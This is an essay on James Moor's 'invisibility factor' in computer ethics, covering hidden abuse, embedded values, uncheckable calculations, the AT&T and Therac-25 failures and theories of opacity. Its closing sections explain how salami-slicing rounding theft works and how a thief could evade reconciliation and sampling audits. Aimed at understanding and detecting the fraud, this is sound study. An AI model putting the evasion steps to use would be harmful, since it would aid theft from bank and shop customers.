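# Moor's invisibility factor: hidden abuse, hidden values and calculations too complex to check

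## What James Moor argued in 1985

The American philosopher James Moor used the term "invisibility factor" for the fact that people who use or depend on computers see very little of what the machines do. A bank customer, for example, sees the deposit and, some weeks later, the interest, but not the calculation in between. Moor thought that this invisibility raised ethical problems of its own, and that anyone who relies on computers has to decide when to trust them.

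Moor (1942–2024) took his first degree in mathematics and his doctorate in the history and philosophy of science, with a dissertation on computer consciousness. He joined Dartmouth College in 1972 and at first taught mainly logic, the philosophy of mind, and a course on philosophy and computers, according to Dartmouth's *Remembering James Moor, Trailblazing Scholar in the Philosophy of Computing*. In *What Is Computer Ethics?*, Moor (1985) mostly tried to explain what the new subject of computer ethics consisted of, and he discussed invisibility only in the last few pages. The essay won the journal *Metaphilosophy*'s competition on the subject.

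Joho the Blog's *Computer Ethics 1985* looks back at a teaching anthology that Deborah Johnson and John Snapper edited that year. The anthology begins with eight essays on codes of conduct for computer professionals, then covers legal liability, privacy, power, and the ownership of software. Most of these topics concern how a profession should behave or how well old rights hold up under new conditions. Moor wanted a more general account of why computers keep giving rise to such questions.

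### The policy vacuum

Moor's account starts from what he calls a policy vacuum. Computers give people new capabilities and therefore new choices, and for many of those choices there is either no rule or a rule that fits badly. (By "policy" Moor means a personal rule of conduct as much as a law.) The task of computer ethics is to work out what the missing rule should be and to justify it. Applying a moral theory is seldom enough, because the vacuum often comes with confusion about concepts. For example, someone who wants a rule for protecting computer programs must first decide whether a program is more like a text, which copyright traditionally covers, a process, which patents cover, or an idea that nobody owns. Stealing a computer along with other office equipment creates no policy vacuum, because it is plainly wrong and the law already covers it.

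### Two arguments for the same conclusion

Moor gives two reasons for thinking that policy vacuums will be common and important. The first is that computers are "logically malleable", meaning that people can shape them to perform any activity they can describe in terms of inputs, outputs and the logical operations connecting them. Because their uses have no obvious limit, he predicts that computers will spread through work, banking, elections and schools until they change what those things are, much as factories changed England in the nineteenth century. Each change will leave people without adequate rules.

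Moor found this convincing. He also saw that it depends on a vision of the future which a reader in 1985 might not share, and so he added an argument that does without the forecast. It begins with the invisibility factor, and it concerns computers as they already were. Moor does not number its steps, but they come to something like this:

1. Most of the time, people know what goes into a computer and what comes out, and have only a dim idea of the processing between the two.
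2. They gain from this. Nobody wants to inspect every transaction, program every step or watch every calculation, and not having to is much of the point of owning the machine.
3. They also become vulnerable, because abuse, unsuitable values or a miscalculation can sit in the part that they do not watch.
4. They cannot remove the vulnerability by watching everything, since that would throw away the gain.
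5. They therefore need policies on when to trust computers and when not to, and often they have none.

Moor leaves the fourth step implicit, but the argument needs it, because otherwise the obvious answer to the third step would be to check. He calls the resulting conflict between efficiency and vulnerability a dilemma. That is perhaps a little strong, since a bank that cannot check every interest payment can still check one in a thousand. Most real policies about trust will be compromises of this kind, and people will argue over how much checking is enough.

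Moor's argument from invisibility assumes much less than his forecast that computers will transform society, and it establishes less too. It applies even if a single bank uses a single computer and banking is otherwise unchanged. People already knew that theft was wrong, and Moor grants that his leading example of computer abuse is ordinary stealing. He counts it as a matter for computer ethics because the computer is essential to it and because nobody has settled which policy would best detect and prevent it. The policy vacuum that invisibility creates is therefore often the lack of a rule for finding out whether wrongdoing is happening, rather than uncertainty about whether it is wrong.

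### Abuse, values and calculations

Moor then describes three ways unseen operations can matter ethically. He orders them by how disturbing he finds them, starting with the most familiar.

Invisible abuse is the intentional use of a computer's unseen operations to do something unethical. Moor's classic example is a programmer who steals the fractions of a cent left over when a bank rounds off interest. He also includes teenagers who broke into other people's computers by telephone, and employers who use a central computer to monitor their staff secretly. In each case, someone knows what the computer is doing and relies on other people not knowing.

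Invisible programming values are value judgments embedded in a program, and they can get there without anyone intending wrongdoing. Moor explains how by comparing programming to building a house. Even a detailed specification leaves many decisions to the builder, and many different houses would satisfy it. A request for a program is likewise far more abstract than the code that fulfills it, so the programmer has to fill the gap with judgments about what is important. Those judgments stay in the finished program, where the person who runs it may never notice them. Moor's main example is SABRE, the airline reservation system that American Airlines promoted. He also describes a case in which the programmers seem to have been unaware of the choice they had made, a training simulator for operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Calling this second case a "value" is a stretch, since most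 people would call it an oversight, but Moor includes it because leaving something out of a program is a decision about what matters, even if no one remembers making it.

Invisible complex calculation is a computation too large for humans to inspect, even when they understand the program behind it. Moor's example is the computer proof of the four colour theorem, a result about colouring maps. Anyone may examine any particular part of the computer's work on the proof, but nobody can examine all of it. *What computers shouldn't do*, a set of teaching notes from the University of St Andrews, gives the later example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. A person may know how Deep Blue works and still not know why it made a particular move. Moor calls this kind of invisibility perhaps the most disturbing, though he does not say exactly why. A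 likely reason is that a careful reader could in principle find the theft in the bank's program or the bias in the reservation program, whereas a careful reader of the four colour program would understand the method without having checked the result.

Moor illustrates the problem of trusting calculations too complex to check with the military's use of computers in decisions about launching nuclear weapons. Computers make mistakes, and there may be no time to confirm what they report, but people deciding without computers might make even more mistakes, and more dangerous ones. A policy of never trusting what one cannot inspect is therefore too simple, because refusing to trust the computer means trusting something else that also makes mistakes.

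### A partial remedy

Moor thinks computers themselves can help make the invisible visible, because they are good at finding and displaying information lost in a mass of data. The bank theft is an example, since he remarks that it may easily go unnoticed unless someone has access to the thief's program or to a sophisticated accounting program.

The catch, Moor writes, is that "we don't always know when, where, and how to direct the computer's attention." An accounting program will find the missing fractions of a cent only if somebody suspects they are worth adding up and tells it to do so. The remedy therefore works best against abuses that people have already thought of. Moor also does not mention that the auditor mostly does not see the accounting program's operations either, so using it means trusting a different machine. That may still be progress if the second machine is simpler or the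 thief had no hand in it, but one would have to show this in each case.

The essay then ends rather abruptly with the demand for policies. Moor offers no test for when people should trust a computer, although he had already asked in a 1979 paper how a machine might show that it was competent to make decisions.

### Earlier warnings

Other people had worried about machines that nobody understood, and some had gone further than Moor did. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), wrote *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). In it he rejected the belief that machines must stay under human control because nothing can come out of them that people have not put in. He cited a draughts program that adjusted its strategy by studying the record of past games and, after ten to twenty hours, could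 beat the man who had programmed it. Wiener accepted that people can in principle understand any machine eventually, but he warned that a machine may finish its task before anyone understands how it is doing it, when criticism is too late to prevent anything. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because he gets no feedback about where his limbs are. Similarly, an off switch is of little use to an operator who lacks the information to know when to press it.

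In Wiener's account, speed causes the harm. Moor's nuclear example is similar, because there is no time to confirm the computer's calculations. But calculations can be too complex to check even without time pressure. Those used to prove the four colour theorem were too long for people to read, though nobody had to act on the result quickly.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought that Wiener's prediction had already come true. His best-known statement of his doubts about computers is the 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, but he had already published the argument about incomprehensible programs in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (Weizenbaum, 1972). He began there with programs he did not object to, such as Mathlab, which did applied mathematics. Mathlab rested on explicit theories, so unless there was a programming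 error, a user who thought a result was wrong was disagreeing with a piece of mathematics, and could argue about it. He contrasted this with the huge systems on which governments and armies relied, including the target selection systems of the Vietnam war. Teams of programmers had patched these together over years, and most of the programmers had left by the time the systems came into use. No single person or small group understood them any longer.

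According to Weizenbaum, the systems therefore made decisions by rules that nobody knew explicitly, and nobody dared to change the rules because substantially changing a system without understanding it would probably break it. He thought that responsibility disappeared along with understanding. His father used to settle arguments by saying "it is written", but Weizenbaum could at least read what was written, imagine the person who wrote it, and disagree. He could not do this with a system in the Pentagon, which in effect had no author.

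These patchwork programs do not fit neatly anywhere in Moor's scheme. They are not necessarily invisible abuse, since nobody need intend any harm. Invisible complex calculation covers runs that are too long to follow even when the program makes sense, but nobody understood these programs any longer. The nearest fit is invisible programming values, if a program can have values when nobody ever chose its criteria as a whole. Moor's essay would have been stronger with a place for this case, which Weizenbaum had described thirteen years earlier.

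The earlier work closest to Moor's is a master's thesis that Weizenbaum supervised, Rosenberg's *Incomprehensible Computer Systems* (1980). It tied the difficulty of understanding large systems to the need to trust them. Rosenberg wrote that people who use the output of such a system must either redo the computer's work or accept its results uncritically, and that their trust makes them vulnerable. This is very nearly the conflict between efficiency and vulnerability that Moor described five years later. Rosenberg also insisted that whether a system is incomprehensible always depends on who is asking and for what purpose. The clerks who use an airline's reservation system every day may find it clear, while the analysts who have to modify it do not.

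Moor's essay has no list of references, and he does not discuss these predecessors in his pages on invisibility. He certainly knew Weizenbaum's views, because his 1979 paper took up Weizenbaum's objection that computers are too alien to human life to make decisions about it. The two men differ most over what to do. Weizenbaum distrusted the habit of asking what technology would make a dangerous system safe instead of asking, as an ordinary person would, whether anybody needed it, and he wanted computer scientists to limit the work they were willing to take on. Moor's partial remedy, using computers to reveal what computers hide, is an example of this habit. Moor could reply that the question of need has already been answered in many banks and hospitals, where people still have to decide how far to believe the output. Both have a point, and they are partly talking about different stages, since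 Weizenbaum's question comes before a system exists and Moor's mostly comes after.

### How readers received the essay

Müller (2022), in *The History of Digital Ethics*, dates the beginning of computer ethics as a small established discipline to the mid-1980s, when Moor's essay, Deborah Johnson's first textbook and three anthologies appeared. He writes that the texts by Moor and Johnson are still the most cited in the field, together with some classic works on privacy. He adds that, as far as he can tell, no paper on digital ethics had yet appeared in leading philosophy journals like *Mind* or *Ethics*. *James Moor's Privacy Framework*, a memorial paper in the journal *Minds and Machines*, credits the essay with defining and shaping the subject. Moor received a Future of Life Award in December 2024, three months after his death, for helping to lay the foundations of ethics and safety in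 artificial intelligence.

Most praise for the essay has gone to its first half. Dartmouth's obituary of Moor summarised the essay in terms of policy vacuums, conceptual muddles, and the formulation and justification of policies, and did not mention the invisibility factor. Moor's bank customer of 1985 could not see what the computer was doing, but she could have known that there was one. Computers have since become harder to notice. Müller observes that until about 2010 a computer was a box that anyone could recognise, and that it now sits inside televisions, cars and telephones, where people often do not perceive it as a computer.

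## Working out what is hidden, from whom and why

Moor described three kinds of invisibility but gave no procedure for telling which kind a case belongs to. Somebody who suspects a program has gone wrong usually does not yet know whether the cause is theft, a bad assumption or an error in a long calculation. Three simpler questions sort cases in much the same way. Did someone intend to hide the cause? Does anyone, including the programmer, know it is there? Could a person find it by looking, given enough time?

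"Given time" has to mean a realistic amount, such as the months an audit might take. With unlimited time, a person could in principle follow any calculation a computer has finished, so the question would not distinguish between cases. Here are the answers for five of Moor's examples from 1985.

| Moor's example | Did someone intend to conceal it? | Does anyone know it is there? | Could a person see it by looking, given time? |
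|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of rounded-off interest | Yes | The thief | Yes, with access to the program |
| Secret monitoring of staff | Yes | The employer | Yes, with access to the central computer |
| SABRE's preference for American Airlines flights | Moor leaves it open | Presumably whoever asked for it | Yes, with access to the program |
| Gap in the Three Mile Island simulator | No | Apparently nobody, until the accident | Yes, if anyone had thought to ask |
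| A possible slip in the four colour calculation | No | Nobody | Any part of it, but not the whole |

How to search for a hidden problem depends on what is hidden, from whom and why. If somebody is concealing something, there is a person to suspect, and the main obstacle is getting hold of the program. If nobody knows about the problem, access helps much less, since the people who wrote the program already had access and noticed nothing. If nobody could read the whole calculation, even a suspicious person with full access needs some other reason to believe the result.

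SABRE is hard to classify. Moor writes that the programmer of a biased reservation service "may or may not be engaged in invisible abuse", because the programmer may have meant the program for one use and the airline may have put it to another. The same code could therefore be abuse at one company and an innocent choice at another, and reading it would not show which. To learn what people intended, one has to question them or read their correspondence. Courts face the same difficulty when they separate fraud from negligence, so the question of intent is still worth asking.

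Bugs are hard to classify. In 1985 Moor mentioned them under invisible programming values, as something even the programmers may not know about. *Computing and the Ring of Invisibility* (Moor and Endicott, 1991), an article for Dartmouth's alumni magazine, instead treated them as a result of complexity. Both choices are reasonable. As with the simulator, nobody intends a bug or knows about it. But a person could see some bugs by looking and not others, and some appear only when two events happen in the wrong order.

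### The ring of Gyges

The 1991 article takes its title from a story in Plato's *Republic*. A shepherd finds a ring that makes him invisible when he turns its setting toward his palm. He goes to court, seduces the queen, kills the king and takes the kingdom. Glaucon, a character in the dialogue, uses the story to challenge Socrates to explain why people should be just if they can get away with injustice. Moor and Endicott call computing a modern version of the ring. They think some people may find the temptation irresistible, but not that computing causes wrongdoing.

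Their main example is Stanley Mark Rifkin, a computer consultant to the Security Pacific National Bank, who used computer codes to move $10.2 million to a Swiss account and bought diamonds with the money. They think he might have escaped if he had not bragged. They also mention a group of New Yorkers who reprogrammed their mobile phones to avoid $40,000 in charges, and an allegation that the car rental company Hertz had its computer produce two estimates for a damaged car, a low one for the repair and a high one for the customer and the insurer.

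These cases differ in what was hidden. A bank will presumably notice sooner or later that $10.2 million has gone, so Rifkin mostly hid his own involvement. The Hertz customer, if the allegation was true, knew whom she was dealing with but did not know that a second estimate existed. The theft of fractions of a cent hides both the thief and the theft. When somebody has intended to conceal something, it helps to ask whether they hid the act or only who did it, because an accountant can find that money is missing without knowing who took it.

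Moor and Endicott add a point that the 1985 essay hardly touched. A person who acts through a computer is often far from the victim and may find the consequences less real. They describe people who would never open someone else's filing cabinet but will scan a stranger's files over a phone line and think of it as a prank. Others release a virus as a way of testing security, or copy software without thinking of it as stealing. Here the harm is hidden from the wrongdoer. The story of the ring does not cover this, because the shepherd was invisible but could see whom he was killing. The three questions don't cover it either, because they concern what the people relying on a computer fail to see.

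It is not clear how much of this behaviour distance explains. The article gives examples rather than a study, and people would behave the same way if they thought nobody would catch them, which is Glaucon's explanation. The two explanations call for different remedies, since better detection would deter someone who expects to get away with it but would do little to deter someone who sees nothing wrong with it.

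### Checking two failures against the record

Moor and Endicott argue that no person or group really understands how some programs will behave in all circumstances. They write that bugs are frustrating because the program itself is in plain view. Anyone with access can read the instructions and still not be certain what the program will do or what conditions it will meet. Moor had described this gap between a program and its calculations in 1985, and it is a good reason to move bugs under complexity.

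Their first example is the failure of the American telephone company AT&T's long-distance network in January 1990. They write that one wayward command in a program of two million shut down the network for hours. According to the company's technical account, which Kemp (1990) reposted as *AT&T Crash Statement*, a switch in New York had a minor hardware problem and stopped taking new calls for four to six seconds while it recovered. When it began sending calls again, the switches connected to it took the first call as a sign that it was back and started to update their records. During those few seconds, two calls arriving within a hundredth of a second of each other could damage data in the processor that linked a switch to the signalling network. The processor then went out of service to restart, its backup took over, and another closely spaced pair of calls disabled the backup too.

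Each switch that recovered started sending out calls, which could set off the same failure in its neighbours. *Cause of AT&T network failure* (Neumann, 1990) reproduces the explanation of Larry Seese, an AT&T director, who called it a chain reaction and said that calls arriving further apart would have done no harm. *All Circuits are Busy Now* (Burke, 1995), a student paper, traces the fault to a misplaced "break", an instruction that makes a program leave the block of code it is in. The program left too large a block, skipped the step that should have dealt with the incoming call, and wrote over data it needed.

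So the single wayward command is about right, but the network did not shut down. Sims (1990), in *A.T.&T. Pinpoints Cause of Phone Disruption*, reported that callers dialled 148 million calls that day and that about 56 per cent went through. More important for classifying the case, engineers could find the flaw by inspecting the software, though they had no particular reason to look there until 15 January. It had passed laboratory tests and had been in all 114 switches since a software update in mid-December. On the day, the engineers did not understand the flaw and steadied the network by reducing the signalling traffic. Once they knew the update was at fault, they went through it closely, found the suspicious passage and reproduced the failure in the laboratory. Because the bug could be found by inspection, it resembles the gap in the simulator more than the four colour calculation.

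In the other example, "at least two workers died in 1986" when a bug caused a linear accelerator to raise a metal plate and release lethal radiation. Moor and Endicott do not name the machine, but it is almost certainly the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, pieced together what happened from lawsuits and the files of American and Canadian regulators. The dead were patients, not workers, two men who received overdoses at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, on 21 March and 11 April 1986. One died five months later and the other after three weeks. The metal plate seems to be a garbled description of the machine's turntable, which rotated different equipment into the beam for electron and X-ray treatment, as the investigation's sidebar *Turntable Positioning* explains.

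The operator had typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, and quickly corrected it. If she did this fast enough, one part of the program missed the change and left the beam set up for X-rays, while another part moved the turntable to the position for electrons. X-ray treatment uses a beam current about 100 times stronger than electron treatment, and relies on equipment on the turntable to weaken the beam before it reaches the patient. The first patient was prescribed 180 rads. Later simulations put the dose at between 16,500 and 25,000 rads, delivered in less than a second. The screen showed "Malfunction 54" and a dose that was too low, so the operator pressed the key to continue.

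How much of this was hidden varied from person to person. The operator saw a message that the hospital's manuals did not explain. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, by his own account asked AECL about other overdoses and was told that it knew of none, although the company was at least aware of an accident in Hamilton, Ontario, seven months before. AECL claimed ownership of the software design. A single programmer had written the software, apparently with very little documentation, and Leveson and Turner found that the company's 1983 safety analysis had left out programming errors. After the first accident, the company's engineers tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce the malfunction. After the second, Hager practised with the operator until he could type fast enough to produce it at will. He found the fault by using the machine, which suggests that reading a program is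 not always the best way to find its errors.

The bug alone does not explain the two men's deaths. An older model, the Therac-20, contained the same bug, but its separate protective circuits kept the beam from turning on. At the University of Chicago, new students who edited the Therac-20's settings in odd ways only blew fuses. Leveson and Turner warn against attributing an accident to a single cause. A medical physicist's later account, *Therac-25 Accidents* (2024), also cites a poor user interface, the obscure error message and the machine's failure to shut itself down for good.

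### Correct programs with unexpected effects

Moor and Endicott then consider software without bugs, running on a computer that works. Their example is the stock market crash of October 1987, when computers traded very large sums very fast to protect investors, as their owners had programmed them to do. Moor and Endicott say there is "little doubt" that this greatly amplified the fall, but they give no figures. In *Is Computer Ethics Unique?* (1996), the philosopher Walter Maner was more careful about a smaller fall in September 1986. He quoted a magazine report that many analysts thought computer-assisted trading had accelerated the drop but had not started it. He also cited the chair of the New York Stock Exchange, who thought that in unsettled markets such trading might amplify changes already under way by as much as 20 per cent.

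The three questions have reassuring answers for any one of these trading programs. Nobody was concealing anything, the programmers knew the rules, and a person could have read them. But nobody foresaw how the programs would behave together once they all reacted to the same prices, and that was not written in any of them. One has to decide what the hidden thing is before asking the questions, and in a market it is the programs' joint behaviour.

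Moor and Endicott worry most about the same thing happening with weapons. Computers react faster than people, so armies have a reason to hand them more decisions, and an accidental exchange of fire might then escalate as fast as the trading did. People would formally be in charge but would have no time to intervene, as Wiener feared in 1960.

### Burrell's forms of opacity

Later writers mostly speak of opacity, meaning that the people relying on a process cannot see or follow its steps. Jenna Burrell distinguished three forms in a 2016 paper on machine learning, which John Danaher summarised in *What's happening inside the black box?* (2016) on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions. Some opacity is deliberate, some comes from people's lack of technical skill, and some comes from a mismatch between how people reason and how algorithms work on very large amounts of data.

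Deliberate opacity includes trade secrets, which Moor's category of invisible abuse does not cover. Google does not want people to know exactly how it ranks web pages, because competitors could copy the method and website owners could exploit it. Everyone knows that Google hides this intentionally. The secrecy may be objectionable, but it is not theft, so intentional concealment is not enough to establish abuse. As a compromise, Danaher suggests letting an independent auditor inspect the system without publishing it, roughly as regulators do with medicines.

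Burrell's point about skill shows that whether a person could see something by looking depends on who looks. Publishing the source code of every program would not help most people, because they cannot read code. The remedies are education or specialists who can explain the code, such as trained journalists, but neither helps if the code stays secret.

The mismatch between algorithms and human reasoning mainly concerns trained models, whose behaviour is set by numbers adjusted on data rather than by rules a person wrote. Philosophical Disquisitions also includes the messy code that large teams assemble from older programs, so Weizenbaum's patchwork military systems fit here too. The Three Mile Island simulator does not clearly fit any of Burrell's forms. Its programmers had not provided for independent faults occurring together, a gap that did not depend on secrecy and took no great skill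 to understand.

### Opaque to whom, and when

The philosopher Paul Humphreys (1950–2022), who worked on computer simulations in science, used the term "epistemic opacity". In his 2009 definition, a process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know everything about it that bears on whether to accept its result. It is essentially opaque if the person, given the kind of being they are, could never know all of this. The academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) paraphrases the idea in more practical terms, as being unable to survey the steps from a known input to a desirable output in time for whoever has to decide. Understood this way, opacity involves a trade-off between the benefit of the output and the time and effort of monitoring the process, which is very close to Moor's conflict between efficiency and vulnerability.

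Humphreys defines opacity relative to a person and a time. The fault in AT&T's switches was opaque to the company's engineers on the Monday afternoon, when callers needed them to understand it, but they understood it by the end of the month. The four colour calculation remains opaque to everybody, however much time passes.

A definition this broad might seem to make everything opaque. When the philosopher Eric Schliesser discussed it in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (2026), a reader objected that he did not know how his refrigerator worked either. Schliesser answered that opacity is relative to the agent who is responsible. Another reader proposed a different test, which is whether the relevant experts can reconstruct the causes after a failure. By that test, refrigerators are hardly opaque, and neither were AT&T's switches. The test suits an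 investigator, but someone who has to act while the system is running needs Humphreys's definition, because it refers to time.

Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, disputes the view that opacity is always relative to a person, arguing that some of the opacity of simulations and machine learning does not come from the limitations of the people looking. Motive plays no part in either Humphreys's definition or this objection to it. A thief's program and a long, honest calculation may be equally opaque to a bank's customers, so anyone who cares about abuse still has to ask about intent.

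### Is this special to computers?

Moor presented invisibility as an important fact about computers, though he may only have rediscovered an older problem. A bank's customers never saw its clerks at work on the ledgers, and nobody sees directly into an official's mind. In *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, Schliesser finds the idea in Adam Smith, who wrote in 1776 that the number of people who contribute to a day-labourer's belongings "exceeds all computation". Discussing large language models, Schliesser adds that rulers set up bureaucracies because they cannot be everywhere at once, and then need auditors because they cannot see what the bureaucracies are doing.

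Maner replies that some ethical problems are unique to computing. He counts a problem as unique if there is no satisfactory analogy with another machine that lets people apply their existing moral intuitions to it. He finds no such analogy for the complexity of software. Aeroplanes were complicated before computers, but engineers understood them through the laws of physics, and no corresponding laws govern software. Testing every input is impractical too, because a routine that accepts only a name, an address and a telephone number would need about 10<sup>66</sup> test cases. He also thinks cheap calculation makes a new kind of theft possible. Taking half a cent a month from each of 100,000 accounts yields $6,000 a year, which is profitable only because each transfer costs far less than the amount moved.

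In this reply, Maner allows only other machines as analogies, so his test excludes the clerks, officials and institutions that the objection was about. He may have shown that computers are unlike aeroplanes, but an organisation of ten thousand people does not run on known laws either, and nobody can test how it will respond to every possible letter.

In *Sorting Out the Uniqueness of Computer-Ethical Issues*, Deborah Johnson (2001) regards the ethical issues around computers as new species of traditional moral issues. This gives up the claim that they are unique but keeps most of what Moor's argument requires. Computers change how people carry out an action, and therefore how easy, cheap and noticeable it is. A company could always have filmed everything its employees did, but it would have been difficult and costly, whereas an automated office records routine work without anyone trying.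 On this view, concealment existed before computers, but rules that worked for ledgers and clerks may fail once the same concealment takes almost no effort or money.

This is enough to create what Moor calls a policy vacuum, because a bank that knows how to supervise clerks may well not know how to supervise a program.

A further reply is that people can challenge human decisions. United Nations University's *Rational Opacity* accepts that institutions have always been opaque, but argues that a flawed human judgment can be questioned, appealed and sometimes overturned, and that this is largely illusory when a system handles millions of decisions a day. The Therac-25 accidents partly support this. When a patient in Georgia told the technician that the machine had burned her, he replied that it was not possible. When the hospital in Yakima, Washington, asked AECL about an injury, it received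 two pages of technical reasons why the machine could not have caused it. But people gave these answers, and their confidence in the machine did as much harm as its opacity.

One of Schliesser's readers proposed a different distinction. The reader argued that a ruler can send an auditor to find out afterwards why an office acted as it did, allowing for lies and poor memories, but that no auditor can do this for an AI model. Schliesser was sympathetic but did not want to rule out future methods. If the distinction holds, it separates trained models from government offices and also from computer systems such as telephone switches, since AT&T's engineers and the physicist in Tyler did find out afterwards what had gone wrong.

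## Finding abuse hidden inside a working program

Engineers searched for the faults in AT&T's switches and the Therac-25 because something had visibly gone wrong. In Moor's classic case of abuse, the program that steals fractions of a cent also pays everyone's interest on time, and the statements look normal, so nobody has that reason to look. Auditors therefore have to work out in advance what traces such a theft would leave.

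### Half a cent at a time

Suppose a bank has 1,000,000 accounts and pays interest every month. The exact interest is rarely a whole number of cents. A legitimate program rounds to the nearest cent, so customers' small gains and losses roughly cancel out. A thief's program rounds every payment down and sends the remainder to the thief's account. The remainder ranges from zero to just under a cent and averages half a cent, so the thief collects about $5,000 a month while no customer loses more than a cent a month.

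The four accounts below come from the National Institute of Justice's *Computer Crime*, a 1989 manual that Donn Parker, a specialist in computer crime, wrote for American investigators and prosecutors.

| Balance | Exact balance after 2.6% interest | Rounded to the nearest cent | Always rounded down | Remainder if rounded down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15.86 | $16.27236 | $16.27 | $16.27 | 0.236 cents |
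| $425.34 | $436.39884 | $436.40 | $436.39 | 0.884 cents |
| $221.75 | $227.51550 | $227.52 | $227.51 | 0.550 cents |
| $61.31 | $62.90406 | $62.90 | $62.90 | 0.406 cents |
| **$724.26** | **$743.09076** | **$743.09** | **$743.07** | **2.076 cents** |

To check its work, the bank adds interest to the total of the old balances and compares the result, $743.09, with the total of the new balances. The customers' accounts hold only $743.07, but the thief's account, which is also on the bank's books, holds the other two cents. The totals match, so the check doesn't reveal the theft.

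Recalculating individual accounts works much better. If an auditor picks 20 at random, a program that rounds correctly should have rounded up about ten of them. The chance that it rounded up none is one half to the 20th power, or about one in a million, so 20 calculations on a pocket calculator are enough to show that something is wrong with the rounding.

Missing fractions do not show that anyone is stealing. *The Deadly Consequences of Rounding Errors* (Varshney 2019) describes a Vancouver stock index of the early 1980s whose software cut off extra decimal places when it should have rounded. The index lost almost half its value in 22 months, though nobody had stolen anything. After programmers corrected the mistake, it went from about 500 at the close on a Friday to over 1,000 on the Monday. To prove theft, an auditor must trace the fractions to the one account in a million that is receiving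 thousands of dollars more interest than its balance should earn. A computer could find that account quickly, but someone has to think of looking for it, a problem Moor had noticed in his own remedy.

A careful thief can also make the sample of 20 much less useful. Parker's manual describes an honest program that keeps a running tally of the leftovers and adds a cent to an account, or removes one, whenever the tally passes a cent. The thief takes the leftovers that would have favoured customers and leaves the rest in the tally, so the program only removes cents from customers' accounts. In Parker's example of 18 accounts, the honest program leaves three accounts a cent short and two a cent over. The thief's program leaves four a cent short and none over except his own, which is up three cents. The total is $3,379.91 either way. An auditor who recalculated 20 accounts would find a few one-cent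 differences in both cases, and would need to check many more to notice that the thief's program produced only shortages. This method limits the thief's profit, which Parker puts at $300 from 180,000 accounts.

### Did anyone ever do it?

Moor gives no name, bank or date for his programmer. Parker wrote in the manual that the theft was often discussed but that "no proven cases have ever been reported". Accountants and auditors told him the trick was older than computers and that a good auditor looks for it.

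Other people who looked for documented cases found little. Shostack, in *The first salami attack?*, asked readers of his security blog for the first documented theft of this kind, which security specialists call a salami attack because the thief takes many thin slices. The best answer was Thomas Whiteside's 1978 book *Computer Capers*, and one reader said he had already looked for a documented case and found none. Snopes' *The Salami Technique* quotes the relevant pages of Whiteside, who reports some thefts of whole cents as fact but describes the rounding version only as something criminals "might" do. Snopes also retells, as legend, the story of a programmer who sent the fractions to an invented employee called Zwana, a name chosen to come last in the alphabet. In the story, the scheme worked for three years, until the company decided to honour the first and last names on its list.

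The story's setting also changes between tellings. In *Computer programmer steals insignificant interest on savings?*, Churchill (1993) wrote that he had heard of a programmer at a bank in Hawaii who made about $40,000 a month this way. He believed it until a business school instructor told him much the same story about somewhere else. The figure is also suspicious, because at half a cent per account per month, $40,000 would require eight million accounts, or about seven for every resident of Hawaii, unless the bank credited interest far more often. In a payroll version, the programmer buys an expensive car, and John, in *salami slicing*, a message to a computer history mailing list in January 2026, called it an urban legend "told in many different varieties".

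The lack of a proven case does not settle the question, because a successful thief would leave no case to report. But the stories usually end with the programmer caught, which should have left a court record or at least a name. Banks also may not have been easy victims. Mitchell (1991), in *Here's a challenge for floating point lovers*, quotes the programmer Henry Spencer, who pointed out that banks knew to watch the partial pennies long before computers. The theft is possible, and somebody may have tried it, but Moor's best-known example of computer abuse is probably folklore.

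His argument still holds, because thefts by programmers are documented, though most were of larger amounts. BRG's *The Story of the First White Hat Hacker* describes what was reportedly the first federal prosecution in the United States for criminal use of a computer, in January 1967. The defendant was a 23-year-old bank programmer, and the sum involved had reached $1,357. When the computer broke down, staff processed accounts by hand and noticed that his was wrong.

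### Reconciling the accounts

The oldest check is reconciliation, which means comparing two records of the same transactions that should match. Even a very small discrepancy can reveal abuse. Kabay, in *Salami Fraud*, recalls the astronomer Cliff Stoll, who refused to ignore a difference of 75 cents between two accounting systems at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory. He found an unknown user, then discovered that somebody was altering the records to hide the use of the system.

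The check works only if the thief has left a mismatch between the two records. The Zulily case shows what can happen when he learns of it. Zulily was an online retailer in Seattle, and in December 2022 the county prosecutor charged one of its former software engineers with theft. According to the King County Prosecuting Attorney's *State of Washington v. Ermenildo Valdez Castro* (2022), the engineer changed the checkout code that February so that some customers' shipping fees went to an account he controlled. By March, Zulily had noticed that its payment processor was collecting less than customers had been billed, and that the difference equalled the missing shipping fees. The company asked the engineer's team to investigate.

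The prosecutor alleges that he then changed the code to stop the discrepancy, and in April introduced a version that charged some customers for shipping twice. Zulily received its full fee and he received another, so the company's records matched and the customers bore the loss. Over the whole scheme, the account took in 30,198 payments, averaging a little under nine dollars, from about 24,500 customers. He had registered it under the name "zulily", presumably so that the charges would not look strange on their card statements.

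He lost his job over a much cruder alleged theft. In May, Zulily's fraud team noticed that he was buying the company's goods at prices he had altered, paying $253.89 for 1,294 items worth $41,096.20. A company security employee found Zulily boxes piled outside his front door. Investigators then read his code and his notes, in which he called the shipping scheme the "OfficeSpace project". CNN (2022) reported that he confirmed to the police that he had named it after *Office Space*, a 1999 comedy about programmers who steal fractions of cents. The film may have inspired the alleged scheme, though the theft it portrays perhaps never happened in real life. These are allegations, and he told the police that Zulily knew about the code and that it was part of a test.

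In the charging papers, prosecutors listed thefts of $110,240.71, $151,645.50 and $40,842.31 and gave the total as $302,278.52, a figure that CNN repeated. The three sums add up to $302,728.52, which is $450 more. Somebody seems to have swapped two digits by accident.

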